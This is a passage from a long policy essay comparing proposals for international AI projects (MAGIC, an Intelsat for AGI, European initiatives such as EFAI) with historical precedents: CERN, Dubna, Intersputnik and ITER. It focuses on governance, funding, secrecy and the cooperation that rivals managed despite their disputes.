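Hausenloy and colleagues would give their consortium the exclusivity that the other two plans lack. Governments that signed the treaty would order cloud-computing companies to block any training run above a set size. The paper suggests a limit of 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of the threshold in MacAskill's draft treaty for an Intelsat for AGI. Development of narrow AI, built for specific tasks, could continue. States that did not sign, or broke the rules, would lose access to advanced chips, their designs and the equipment for making them.

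The consortium would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, and try to make provably safe versions. It would build more capable models only if it succeeded. Its first products would probably be scientific discoveries such as medical treatments, which it could share with every member at little cost.

In proposing a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), Hausenloy and colleagues cite CERN and ITER as projects that keep control of a technology by concentrating resources in one place. But CERN controls only the machines it owns, and any country may build its own particle accelerator. MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, so it is much closer to the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946.

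MAGIC's enforcement would be weaker than the Baruch Plan's. Each government would police its own territory, as in Gromyko's counter-proposal, though the other signatories would check that it did. The paper proposes export controls against a state that cheats, but these would have little effect on a state that already had enough chips or could make its own.

The consortium would also put its work in a single facility, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore. The American consultants, by contrast, planned to scatter the atomic plants. A great power that seized MAGIC's only site would have the world's most advanced AI and no legal competitor. Hausenloy and colleagues consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative, mainly to encourage different lines of research, but they warn that it would be harder to secure.

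The threshold would have to fall as training methods improve, and Hausenloy and colleagues propose lowering it over time. If better methods cut the required computation tenfold, a model that once needed 10²⁴ operations would need only 10²³, and anyone could train it legally until the members lowered the limit. In 2023 perhaps thirty organisations in the world could gather enough chips to train a leading model, according to an estimate by the researcher Lennart Heim that the paper cites. Each reduction in the threshold would bring more companies and universities under the ban and give inspectors more sites to watch.

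Most members would also have to accept a ban on their own advanced work without taking part in the consortium's. Hausenloy and colleagues want all states to be able to join, but they concede that security may require "narrow participation in the most advanced research". Each excluded government would have to trust the participants with technology it had promised not to develop. Hausenloy and colleagues set aside the question of whether states would agree to this.

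### Why CERN can publish and an AI project may not

CERN can give away its results, such as the papers that announced the Higgs boson, because they are no substitute for its 27-kilometre accelerator. But an AI project that published its model's weights would give away much of what its members had paid for, and outsiders could train the model further for purposes the members had ruled out.

If the project kept the weights secret, its members would lack the reassurance that publication gives at CERN. They would wonder whether the host government had made a copy, and outsiders would wonder what the project was preparing. Brundage tries to solve this by keeping the weights secret but being open about the organisation. Outsiders would know who could use the AI and who could change its goals, and whistleblowers could expose false claims by its leaders. This might work for the rules and the chain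 of command, which the project can publish without helping a thief much.

Research results are harder to classify, even in a laboratory devoted to safety. Hausenloy and colleagues give the example of a method that lets a smaller and more controllable model match the abilities of a larger one. If published openly, the same method could make the largest models much more powerful. They therefore propose vetting research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries. The consortium's own scientists would work in separate groups, submit to background checks and monitoring of their private lives, and could go to prison for revealing secrets.

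Hausenloy and colleagues say that CERN scientists need a security clearance to work with classified information. This is hard to reconcile with CERN's convention, and CERN is in any case a poor precedent for a laboratory where secrecy is the norm.

A project could let its members use a model over the internet without giving them the weights, but whoever controlled the data centres could then cut off their access. European governments already worry that American companies could do this. According to TRT Haber's *AB hızla sanayide yapay zekayı kullanmayı planlıyor*, Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, pointed out in late 2026 that the United States had restricted foreign access to its most advanced models in June. China had proposed export controls on model weights in October. She warned that if Europe had to rely on foreign AI, its progress would be at the mercy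 of others.

### What Europe has done

Von der Leyen took up the comparison with CERN in July 2024, when she promised a European AI Research Council that would pool the continent's resources. The Centre for Future Generations' *EU needs a CERN moment* quotes the pledge with approval. The Commission has since started several programmes, but none is a single laboratory on the scale the think tank wanted. RAISE is meant to coordinate existing researchers. The Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) announced a contest to fund one project to train a frontier model.

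The largest sum is for data centres. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* reports that the EU is mobilising about €30 billion for seven "AI gigafactories". The Centre for Future Generations proposed spending roughly the same amount on its laboratory, but the gigafactories would provide computing capacity without a common research programme or staff.

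CAIRNE, a network of European AI researchers, complained that the European Commission's initiatives lacked CERN's defining features. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* makes the same comparison, stressing that CERN's founders signed a binding treaty and pooled their resources to do what none could do alone. The article also traces CERN to Europe's need to master "atomic technology" and secure its sovereignty. This is misleading, because a European AI laboratory that aimed at sovereignty would take on the kind of work that CERN's founders left to national governments.

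France, Germany and the Commission came closer to a shared laboratory in November 2025, when they announced the European Frontier AI Initiative. They promised the best-funded non-profit project of its kind in the world, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative*. The think tank welcomed the plan but warned the founders to protect sensitive research from spies and to avoid making every decision by consensus. By January, thirty leading researchers had backed the initiative and its launch was due in late March, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers*.

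In July 2026 the European Commission was still gathering advice. Its *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* (2026) summarises the views of more than a hundred experts, who thought the next one or two years could be decisive. They stressed that private investment drives frontier AI, and that Europe should first deal with its shortages of computing power, energy and capital. Only some recommended adding public support for a few risky projects. The OECD's *Frontier AI Initiative* (2026) described the programme that month as a way to coordinate research and support investment, a much more modest plan than a laboratory. Germany had meanwhile started its own €125 million programme to encourage new European AI laboratories, according to TechCentral.ie's *Germany allocates €125m to pan-European AI lab effort* (2026).

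In Paris on 2 December 2026, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Italy, Finland, Luxembourg and Poland launched a laboratory called the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). It is probably the earlier project under a new name. The Commission supports it, and MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* had described plans for a non-profit laboratory that would study "world models", which predict how a physical scene will change. EFAI is also a non-profit, and its research includes world models.

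According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, the seven states plan to form a consortium to pool public computing capacity. The consortium would own a non-profit company, which would hire the researchers and choose the projects. Private partners have promised €800 million over five years, partly in computing time and engineering help. The founding partners include the German company Schwarz Digits and the American chipmaker AMD, although the French presidency's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) presented the venture as one for "sovereign" research.

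The states are also considering contributing 100 million hours a year on graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing. That equals about 11,400 processors running continuously. The Centre for Future Generations wanted 400,000, in 200,000 superchips of two processors each. EFAI would have less than 3% as many processors, and its total resources of just over €1 billion are about a thirtieth of the budget the think tank proposed.

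EFAI does not need to match that budget if it keeps to its stated purpose. According to Libnanews, it is meant for research that costs too much for a university team and is too far from the market for most investors. This is close to what Marcus proposed in 2017. The founders say they believe in open science, but they hope to create companies from some of the results and have not settled the terms for publishing model weights. Operations should begin in the second quarter of 2027, once the founders have chosen a director, set up the consortium and the company, and reserved the computing time.

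### The case for a treaty first

Chatham House, a British think tank, describes CERN's wider legacy as enabling countries to expand scientific knowledge together. A similar laboratory could expand knowledge of AI safety, but it could not make a company act on that knowledge. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that modest versions of the idea would therefore add little safety. It also argues that versions strong enough to control frontier AI are unrealistic, and that campaigners should push for a treaty with inspections, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

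The writer cites the protection of the ozone layer as a precedent. States agreed on general aims in the 1985 Vienna Convention and on limits for harmful chemicals in the 1987 Montreal Protocol, then tightened the limits as experts reviewed the evidence. Political agreement came first and gave technical experts a process to work in. By this reasoning, governments need not wait for a laboratory to solve AI safety before they negotiate.

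Still, inspectors need something they can measure. The ozone negotiators could count tonnes of chemicals, but there is no settled way to prove that an AI system is safe. Brundage points out that sceptical outsiders would need to check a system's safety without exposing it to theft, and that nobody has worked out how. A modest joint laboratory could develop such methods even if it had no authority over anyone. This is a good reason to build one, but governments needn't delay a treaty until the methods are ready.

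The argument against the strong versions is harder to answer. MAGIC needs a ban on advanced work outside the consortium and inspections to enforce it, so it already contains most of the treaty the LessWrong writer wants. It also adds a laboratory, whose members must agree on staff, secrets and who may use its AI. If governments could not agree on the ban alone, these extra questions would seem to make agreement less likely. Hausenloy and colleagues would answer that the laboratory makes the ban attractive by offering every member a share of the benefits. That depends on whether governments want those benefits more than they fear the few states that would control the laboratory.

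The LessWrong writer would support joint development as part of a credible pause that brought Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI into one project, but sees little sign of this, remarking that the companies "cannot hold hands" even at an international summit in Delhi.

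## Intersputnik and Dubna, the Soviet bloc's joint ventures

The Soviet Union and its allies answered CERN and Intelsat with joint ventures of their own. In March 1956, eighteen months after CERN's convention came into force, eleven communist states founded the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) at Dubna, north of Moscow. In 1971, seven years after the first Intelsat agreements, nine communist states signed a treaty creating Intersputnik, a satellite communications organisation. CERN and Intelsat had helped western and neutral countries work together, but could not stop the Soviet bloc from doing the same.

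### How two Soviet laboratories became an international institute

Dubna began as part of the Soviet bomb programme. On 26 January 1946, the programme's scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, wrote to its political chief, Lavrentiy Beria. Kurchatov wanted to build a cyclotron more powerful than the American physicist Ernest Lawrence's, according to a history published by JINR (2026). In the same month, Byrnes asked Acheson's committee to study atomic control.

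The work stayed secret until the mid-1950s, when the Soviet government began to let its nuclear scientists meet foreigners, and a large group of them attended a United Nations conference in Geneva in 1955. The following year, the Soviets turned one of their classified nuclear laboratories into an open institute, as a socialist counterpart to CERN (da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov, *Socialist Internationalism and Science Diplomacy Across the Iron Curtain*). A description published by CERN (2000) calls the institute's founding "clearly a political response" to CERN's.

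Dubna's members received a working laboratory, while CERN's had to build theirs from nothing. Under JINR's *Agreement on the Establishment of a Joint Institute for Nuclear Research*, the Soviet Union handed over two institutes of its Academy of Sciences with all their buildings and equipment. One had an accelerator that brought protons to 680 million electronvolts, and the other had a machine designed to reach about fifteen times that energy. The members also planned to add a research reactor. Rabi had wanted to keep reactors out of CERN because he expected governments to quarrel over them. Dubna's members perhaps had less to quarrel over, since the Soviet Union was far ahead of its partners in nuclear technology and the reactor would stand on its soil.

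The founders divided the costs very unequally.

| Founding state | Share of Dubna's costs (%) |
|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 47.25 |
| China | 20 |
| East Germany and Poland | 6.75 each |
| Czechoslovakia and Romania | 5.75 each |
| Hungary | 4 |
| Bulgaria | 3.6 |
| Albania, Mongolia and North Korea | 0.05 each |

The agreement ruled out any link between a state's payments and its influence. A majority of the member states elected the director, so six governments that together paid only 13.5% of the costs could in theory have chosen one against the wishes of the Soviet Union and China. In practice, most of these governments depended on Soviet support, and the institute depended on Soviet buildings and machines. If the members closed the institute, the Soviet Union would get everything back and pay the others for their share of the investment.

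China was the only other large contributor, and it left after nine years. Its physicists had done well at Dubna, where their results included the discovery of a new particle, the antisigma-minus hyperon, according to *Chinese Scientists in Dubna (1956-1965)*. But China and the Soviet Union fell out in the early 1960s, which hampered the scientists' work. In June 1965, at a meeting on the institute's next five-year plan, Chinese representatives announced that their country would withdraw on 1 July (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1965).

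China then asked for its money back. The founding agreement provided for compensation if the whole institute closed, but not if one member left. The Soviet finance ministry refused to settle the claim. It argued in its reply that the institute was an international organisation, so its own governing bodies should handle a member's departure (*Letter, USSR Ministry of Finance to the Ministry of Finance*, 1966, Wilson Center Digital Archive). China had paid a fifth of the costs of a laboratory in another country, and once the two governments fell out, it had no practical way to recover its share.

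### Why the Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat

Soviet delegates complained to the Americans in June 1964 that Intelsat would allocate votes by telephone traffic. According to the US Central Intelligence Agency's secret memorandum *Intersputnik* (1972), the Soviet Union would have had 0.5% of the votes if it had joined that year, against 61% for the United States. Britain's share was about seventeen times as large as the Soviet one would have been. Membership would have cost the Soviet Union only $1 million, or 0.5% of the $200 million estimated for Intelsat's first satellites, but the country that had launched the world's first satellite would have had almost no say over the system.

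The Soviets also saw Intelsat's aim of a single global system as hostile to their own Molniya satellites, the first of which reached orbit in April 1965. They objected, too, to the rule that Intelsat members belong to the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. East Germany, North Vietnam, North Korea and communist China did not belong to it, and the Soviets thought the Americans had chosen the rule to exclude those countries.

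The Soviet Union might not have joined Intelsat even under a different voting formula. It had the rockets to launch its own satellites, and it kept Intersputnik going after Intelsat's members reduced the American vote in 1973.

China could raise similar objections to MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI. Even if it bought every share on offer to outsiders, its stake would be less than half the American one. China would also have to stop training its own frontier models, whereas the 1964 agreements would not have required the Soviet Union to give up Molniya. The Soviet Union refused that easier offer, even though satellite communications had much less military importance than AGI.

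### One vote each and one country's rockets

The Soviet Union presented its plan for Intersputnik to other communist governments in April 1967. In August 1968 eight states sent a draft to the United Nations for a conference on outer space in Vienna. They invited every country to join and promised each member one vote, an attraction for governments that disliked American control of Intelsat. According to the CIA, the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia, one of the eight, embarrassed the sponsors while the proposal was before the conference.

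Nine governments signed the final treaty in Moscow on 15 November 1971: the eight sponsors (the Soviet Union, Bulgaria, Cuba, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Mongolia, Poland and Romania) and East Germany. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the "Intersputnik" International System* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1973) gave each of them one seat and one vote on a governing board. The board was supposed to seek unanimity, but if it failed, two thirds of the members, or six of the nine, could decide. A member that voted against a decision was not bound by it if it put its reservations in writing.

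Intersputnik's members would contribute money according to their use of the satellites, as Intelsat's did, and share any profit in the same proportions, but their use would not affect their votes. The treaty also provided compensation for states that left, an issue that had caused trouble at Dubna. They would get back what they had paid into the common fund, less wear and tear on the equipment.

These rules gave the smaller members less power than they seemed to. Until the end of 1973, members would use channels on Soviet satellites for free. After that they would lease channels from whichever members had satellites, and Intersputnik might later own satellites itself. Members with "appropriate facilities" would launch them, and only the Soviet Union had such facilities. The CIA expected equality to prove "more apparent than real" for this reason, and because Intersputnik's headquarters would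 be in Moscow. The agency had an interest in belittling a Soviet project, but the treaty supports its reading, because the other eight governments needed the Soviet Union to launch any satellite, even though they could outvote it on the board.

An AI venture with equal votes would have the same weakness if one member owned the data centres. America's allies in Intelsat also depended on American rockets, but the supermajority rule gave them some influence over Intelsat's decisions.

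Intersputnik was also very small. The CIA compared the two organisations in May 1972.

| | Intelsat | Intersputnik |
|---|---|---|
| Member states | 83 | 9 |
| Working satellites | 7 | None, with a prototype in testing |
| Ground stations | More than 50 | One known outside the Soviet Union, in Mongolia |
| Votes on the governing board | Weighted by investment and use | One for each member |

Intersputnik's reach was also limited because the Molniya satellites followed elongated orbits that gave good coverage only of the northern hemisphere. To reach most of Africa, Asia and South America, the Soviet Union needed geostationary satellites, which it had postponed. The CIA predicted that Intersputnik would mainly carry television programmes between communist countries. It thought that eastern Europe had too little international traffic to justify so many ground stations economically, but that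 the Soviet armed forces would gain better links to their commanders there. Western European governments had refused to let Intelsat become half-military in 1964, but Moscow's allies could hardly object to military use of Intersputnik.

Forethought cites Intersputnik's small size as evidence of Intelsat's success. Intelsat won the competition for members and customers, but the Soviet bloc still got a system that the United States did not control. By the 1980s Intersputnik was planning ground stations in Syria, Libya, Algeria, Vietnam and Cambodia. *The Intersputnik System* reports that Poland was earning about a million dollars a year by carrying communications between Spain and South America. A small rival might do a great deal of harm in frontier AI, although it does little in telephone service.

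### Contacts between the blocs

Soviet and CERN scientists probably first met informally at the Geneva conference of 1955. Two years later Marian Danysz, a Polish physicist and one of Dubna's deputy directors, visited CERN. CERN's *The Ties That Bind* (2000) says that he and the director-general, Cornelis Bakker, agreed to exchange scientists and do joint experiments. CERN's archivists, however, describe the exchange as only a suggestion in 1957, and say that little happened until Nikolai Bogolubov of Dubna raised it again in February 1959. Bakker was in favour, but he consulted CERN's member states before reporting to the Council that December.

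After that the contacts grew. From the 1960s, CERN and Dubna ran joint summer schools for young physicists. In 1967 CERN signed an agreement with a Soviet institute at Protvino, which was about to open the most powerful accelerator of its type in the world, and supplied equipment and expertise for it (CERN Courier, *The seeds of East-West collaboration*, 1999). *Competing for Collaboration on Particle Accelerators in the Multipolar Cold War World* (Hof, Panoutsopoulos and Silva Neto) traces how such agreements let more and more people travel between laboratories in western Europe, the Soviet Union and the United States up to the 1970s.

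These exchanges are the best evidence that scientific contact can survive without political agreement. Moscow and Washington had failed to agree on atomic control in the 1940s and were building ever larger arsenals, yet physicists from both blocs kept working together. It helped that each side had something the other wanted, and that CERN published its results anyway, so a Soviet visitor could learn few secrets there. Similarly, rival AI projects might exchange safety research if it revealed little about how to build more capable models. But the physicists' contacts were not designed to slow the arms race and did not slow it.

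The two satellite systems also came to share one very sensitive job, carrying the hotline that lets Washington and Moscow communicate directly in a crisis. In the early 1970s the two governments agreed to run it over both Molniya and Intelsat satellites. The Soviet Union would build a ground station for Intelsat's satellites, and the United States would build one for Molniya's. According to the CIA, the negotiators worded the agreement so that the Soviets could use Intelsat without dealing formally with it as an organisation. Soviet officials also asked whether they could use the station's spare capacity commercially. The arrangement allowed both governments to have the reliable link they needed in case of war without first settling their dispute over votes.

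### CERN's break with Russia

The fall of communism brought CERN and Dubna closer. In 1992 they signed an agreement under which Dubna helped to build the Large Hadron Collider and its detectors, according to CERN Courier's *CERN and JINR sign new agreement* (2010). CERN signed a separate agreement with Russia in 1993. Several former communist states became members of both laboratories. Russian workers melted down more than a million brass shell casings from the Soviet navy's wartime stocks to make parts for one detector, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). By early 2022, about a thousand scientists from institutes in Russia worked at CERN, including several hundred from Dubna.

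Within two weeks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, CERN's Council suspended Russia's observer status and ruled out new projects with Russian institutions. Later in March, the Council applied similar measures to Dubna and stopped exchanging money, equipment and staff with it. In December 2023, the Council decided to let its agreements with Russia and Belarus expire. Cooperation with Belarus ended on 27 June 2024 and with Russia on 30 November, as CERN (2023) had announced. CERN stressed that it would keep working with Russian scientists employed elsewhere, and about 90 of those affected found posts at other institutes.

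The break with Russia did CERN fairly little damage. Its partners had to cover 2.3 million Swiss francs a year in running costs and replace 50 million francs' worth of parts and work that Russia had promised instead of cash. Both sums are small beside CERN's annual budget. Mikhail Kovalchuk, who runs the Kurchatov Institute and advises President Putin, called the return of Russian scientists a "gift".

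CERN treated Dubna separately because Dubna is formally an international organisation. Their agreement was due to renew automatically in January 2025 for another five years unless one side gave six months' notice. In June 2024 the CERN Council voted on whether to end it. CERN does not publish such votes, but Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024), which reprints an investigation by the outlet T-invariant, reports that 13 of the 23 member states wanted to end the agreement. They needed two thirds, or 16 states. Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia* reports that only Hungary clearly opposed the break and many countries abstained, so if both reports are right, the abstentions kept the agreement in force.

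Opponents of the decision think Dubna is international mainly in name. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist who works on a CERN experiment, told Physics Today that Russia supplies nearly 80% of Dubna's budget and 93% of its employees. The Soviet Union paid less than half of the budget in 1956. One of Ukraine's representatives at CERN alleges in ZN.UA's *False Neutrality Of Russian Science* that Dubna's scientists have worked on fuel cells for drones and on ways to find defects in missile parts. The writer is a party to the dispute, and CERN has answered only that its own collaborations are peaceful. But the CERN Council's *Decision-making in respect of renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022) acknowledged Dubna's close ties to the Russian government.

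Supporters of CERN's link with Dubna, such as the German physicist Hannes Jung, want to keep a channel open for the future. Only Dubna scientists who already worked with CERN may now take part, and they cannot start new joint projects. A CERN spokesman described relations as symbolic. On the Russian side, Kovalchuk has forbidden his staff to join Dubna as a way back into CERN.

These restrictions were still in place in mid-2026, according to CERN's guidance for Dubna's scientists, *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR*. Dubna celebrated its seventieth anniversary that March with 15 member states, according to 360.ru's *Объединенный институт ядерных исследований отпраздновал 70-летие* (2026). In May, scientists from Dubna and the Chinese Academy of Sciences met in Beijing to discuss Chinese physicists' work at Dubna before 1965. Dubna's agreement with CERN should now run until January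 2030.

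## ITER and cooperation between Cold War rivals

Of the four ventures that writers on AI cite most, only ITER began as a joint project of the main Cold War rivals. It is an experimental fusion reactor at Cadarache in southern France, and its members are the European Union, the United States, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and India. ITER grew out of one sentence that President Ronald Reagan and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on in Geneva in November 1985. Engineers are still assembling the reactor four decades later.

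### Why fusion was safe to share

ITER is meant to release energy by joining the nuclei of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. At more than 150 million degrees Celsius, they form a plasma, a gas so hot that its electrons have separated from the nuclei. No solid container could hold it, so magnets keep it away from the walls of a doughnut-shaped chamber called a tokamak. The historian Patrick McCray (2014), in *A (Con)Fusion of Money and Politics*, calls the reactor "a giant teakettle". A power station would use the heat from fusion to boil water and make electricity.

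Hydrogen bombs also use fusion, but they need an atomic bomb to set it off. A tokamak cannot explode in this way, because the plasma cools and the reaction stops as soon as the magnets stop confining it. Fusion still has some connection with weapons, because the neutrons it releases can turn uranium into plutonium. The Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised the US Congress, reported in *Starpower* (1987) that Soviet planners hoped to use these neutrons to breed fuel for ordinary nuclear power stations. But a state that wanted plutonium for bombs could make it far more easily in an ordinary reactor.

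In *The ways and means of ITER*, the historian Anna Åberg (2021) argues that fusion suited diplomacy once governments had opened up their research in 1958, because it was prestigious but carried no short-term risks. Governments could cooperate on it knowing that useful results were a long way off. On the day of the Geneva statement, the White House's *Magnetic Fusion Research* (1985) predicted fusion energy only for the "mid-to-late twenty-first century". The US Department of Energy saw little commercial risk in sharing the technology because it had so few commercial uses.

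The rivals were also fairly equal in fusion research. In the late 1960s, Soviet scientists made a breakthrough with the tokamak, their own invention, and foreign laboratories adopted the design. A 1984 study by the National Academies described the American, European, Japanese and Soviet programmes as "of comparable magnitude". In 1978 the Soviet Union proposed an international tokamak, and scientists from all four programmes began studying one, called INTOR, at the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 soured relations, but the scientists were still working together in 1985, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Geneva summit fuels hopes for tapping fire of the stars*.

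### What Reagan and Gorbachev agreed

Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who ran the Soviet fusion programme, had known Gorbachev since their student days and advised him on science. In ITER's *Conceived in Geneva, born in Reykjavik, baptized in Vienna*, Velikhov recalls that in fusion the Soviet Union could work with any country "on equal terms". According to McCray, Velikhov prompted the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, to ask the American Secretary of State, George Shultz, to put fusion on the summit's agenda.

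Gorbachev's more urgent aim in Geneva was to get Reagan to abandon the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", a programme to build defences against nuclear missiles, partly in space. According to the National Security Archive (2005), a research group that publishes declassified documents, he hoped Reagan would return to a reading of an earlier treaty under which SDI would have to be abandoned, but he did not succeed. The two sides' agendas differed so much that they had not drafted a final statement in advance.

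The *Joint Soviet-United States Statement on the Summit Meeting in Geneva* (1985), reprinted by the American Presidency Project, covers fusion last, after arms control, air safety, cancer research and sports on television. The leaders "advocated the widest practicable development of international cooperation" in obtaining fusion energy, for the benefit of all mankind. They did not commit to building a reactor, and named no partners, budget or date.

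In Geneva, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to open consulates in New York and Kiev, and they watched their officials sign an agreement on scientific and cultural exchanges. The sentence on fusion was one of the vaguer items in their joint statement. William Martin, who was on Reagan's National Security Council staff, overstated the result on fusion when he later called it "the only tangible product agreed upon" at the summit.

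Officials in Washington disagreed over whether to cooperate with the Soviets on fusion. Charles Newstead, a State Department physicist, remembered "shouting matches" in the White House Situation Room with officials who feared that cooperation would give away the secrets of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). They had some grounds for concern, because American fusion programmes had developed or used many of the technologies that SDI was investigating, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. Supporters of the project replied that adapting these technologies for weapons was costing the United States billions of dollars, and might take the Soviets as much skill as inventing them. They also pointed out that the Americans had learned from Soviet work, for example on the gyrotron, a powerful microwave generator.

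Supporters thought the Americans could deal with any risky component separately, by asking the Soviets to supply it, restricting its use or redesigning the reactor to do without it. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that if the partners used old technology to protect new secrets, the reactor would perform less well and they would have less reason to build it.

The White House announced that the United States and its allies would keep to the rules of COCOM, an informal group of Western countries that restricted exports to the communist bloc. The United States also insisted that its allies take part. In January 1986, two months after the summit, the United States signed an agreement with Japan and the European Community to pool results from their large tokamaks, as The Press' *Nuclear fusion pact* (1986) reported, but the agreement did not include the Soviet Union.

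In 1987 the Office of Technology Assessment still considered the transfer of military technology the most significant issue for the United States in building a joint reactor. American agencies disagreed about how serious the issue was, and the office expected that only the President could settle it. ITER's account, by contrast, gives the impression that the objections in Washington soon disappeared.

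### From the summit to the treaty

The plan for a specific reactor came about a year after the Geneva summit. Harding, Khanna and Orbach (2012), in *Science & Diplomacy*, date it to just after Reagan and Gorbachev met again in Reykjavik in October 1986. In March 1987, delegates from the United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and the European Community met in Vienna and chose the name ITER.

The ITER partners began cautiously, with a joint conceptual design that lasted from 1988 to the end of 1990. American officials expected this stage to cost $150–200 million in total, with the United States paying $15–20 million a year. Any partner could withdraw when the stage ended. Each sent ten people to Garching, near Munich, and paid their salaries. An American chaired the council, a Soviet scientist the technical committee and a Japanese official the management committee. The council took every decision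 unanimously. Because the partners were only producing a design, the Americans did not have to share sensitive manufacturing technology.

ITER's engineering design began in September 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved and Russia had taken its place. The Cold War rivals had therefore collaborated only on earlier design work, not on building a reactor. This makes ITER a much weaker precedent for cooperation between enemies than its present size suggests.

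The second stage went badly. The United States, Japan and the European Community each offered to host the design team, and none would withdraw. A task force concluded that a single site would be best, but the parties split the team between San Diego, Naka and Garching and made Moscow the council's official seat. The reactor kept growing as designers tried to satisfy every party, and the first director, Paul-Henri Rebut, stepped down in 1994. He later said that the search for compromise had often overridden the needs of the project.

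The United States left ITER in 1998. Åberg thinks that money and domestic politics mattered more than the project's technical troubles. According to *The ITER Decision and U.S. Fusion R&D*, in Issues in Science and Technology, annual American spending on fusion had fallen from about $600 million in the late 1970s (in 1995 dollars) to $232 million. Oil had also become cheaper, and Washington no longer needed a project to improve relations with Moscow. Japan asked for a three-year delay, and Russia could not pay its full share. The remaining parties halved the cost of the design by making the reactor smaller. They also gave up on reaching ignition, the point at which fusion keeps the plasma hot without outside heating.

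In 2003 the United States returned to ITER, and China and South Korea joined. India followed in 2005. The members argued over where to build the reactor. The Office of Technology Assessment had predicted trouble over the site and expected that neither superpower would take part if the other was the host. The final candidates were Cadarache in France and Rokkasho in Japan. The United States supported Japan, around the time of the Iraq War, which France opposed. McCray describes ITER in these years as a tool for rewarding countries that followed American foreign policy.

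Japan gave up its bid to host the reactor in 2005 in return for extra research posts and contracts, the right to nominate the director-general, and European money for fusion research in Japan. Spain had already withdrawn its own site in favour of Cadarache, and in compensation Barcelona got the agency that organises Europe's contribution. According to PPPL's *Recent U.S. ITER Activities*, ministers from the seven members signed the treaty on 21 November 2006, exactly twenty-one years after the statement in Geneva.

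### What members contribute and receive

Europe, as host, covers about 45% of the construction costs, and the other six members cover about 9% each. Åberg estimates that 85–90% of the project's funding is in kind, meaning that members have their own industries make reactor parts and ship them to Cadarache.

The Office of Technology Assessment recommended in-kind contributions in 1987 because exchange rates change, governments have different budget cycles, and the Soviet Union was short of Western currency. Such contributions also keep public money at home. Paying a country's own engineers to learn a new technology is easier to defend in its parliament than sending money to France.

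To compare the parts, the designers invented a unit called the ITER credit, which gives each task a fixed value whatever it costs the member that does it. If a magnet is worth 100 credits, a country that makes it for $80 million and one that makes it for $150 million each receive 100 credits, and the second bears the extra cost itself. This makes contributions nominally fair without anyone comparing wages in Russia with wages in Japan. It also makes ITER's true cost hard to know, because no single organisation pays all the bills.

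Every ITER member, including one that pays only 9% of the costs, may use inventions that arise from the project in its own public fusion research, whichever country made them. Members keep more control over technology they already owned. The treaty requires members to use equipment and technology from the project only for peaceful purposes. But it does not restrict what they do with technology they develop on their own, and several of them have nuclear weapons. CERN's ban on military work likewise does not cover what its members develop on their own.

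### The cost of dividing the work

Every member wanted to learn from the project, so they often divided the same component among several countries. Europe and South Korea both make sections of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that surrounds the plasma. Russia and China make the same type of magnetic coil. Akko Maas, an ITER official, told Åberg that any engineer would advise using one manufacturer for the vessel, because it is the reactor's first safety barrier. In 2022 engineers found that the edges of some Korean sections did not match closely enough for welders to join them safely. A single manufacturer could have made the same mistake, but it would not have had to coordinate with another on a different continent.

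ITER's central staff must fit the parts together, but they have little power over the governments and companies that make them. If a company is late, the director cannot simply give the contract to another. The other members then have to wait while still paying for staff and buildings at the site. Åberg reports that a 2015 evaluation almost ended the project, which then got new leadership and a new timetable.

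The table shows how the estimates have changed. The early estimates are for first plasma, but the 2024 estimate is for the start of research with a more complete machine, so they aren't strictly comparable.

| Date of estimate | Expected start | Approximate cost of construction |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | €5 billion |
| 2014 | 2020 | €13–16 billion |
| 2016 | 2025 | €20 billion |
| 2024 | 2034 | €25 billion |

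Under the 2024 timetable, ITER will not run on its full deuterium-tritium fuel until 2039. Even then it will remain an experiment and will not supply electricity.

Dividing the work explains only part of the delay, since nobody has built a tokamak of this size before and the early estimates were probably too low. But the people who run ITER accept that its organisation has slowed it down. Maas said that no experienced project manager would choose to build a reactor this way. G.S. Lee, ITER's deputy director-general, told Åberg that the members could build it this way or not at all, and that not building it would be worse.

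A joint project can also commit everyone to one design too early. The Energy Research Advisory Board (1986), which advised the US Department of Energy, recorded a concern that an international tokamak would draw attention away from other kinds of reactor that might be better. Private companies are now trying some of these alternatives. Monocle reports that a growing number of entrepreneurs think ITER is slower than it needs to be, and that demand for electricity from AI data centres has increased interest in fusion. If one of these companies succeeds first, it will have no duty to share its inventions with ITER's members.

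### Russia after 2022

Russia remained a member of ITER after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, even though the European Union and the United States imposed heavy sanctions on it. It continued to make parts for the reactor, and in November 2022 it shipped one of the large ring-shaped magnets from St Petersburg to France. CERN, by contrast, ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in 2024.

Russia was only an observer at CERN, which could replace the Russian contributions fairly cheaply. At ITER, Russia is a full member under a treaty, and its factories were making essential components for the reactor. If the other members had expelled it, they would have had to find new manufacturers and redo years of work. In-kind contributions slowed ITER down, but they also made it harder to break up.

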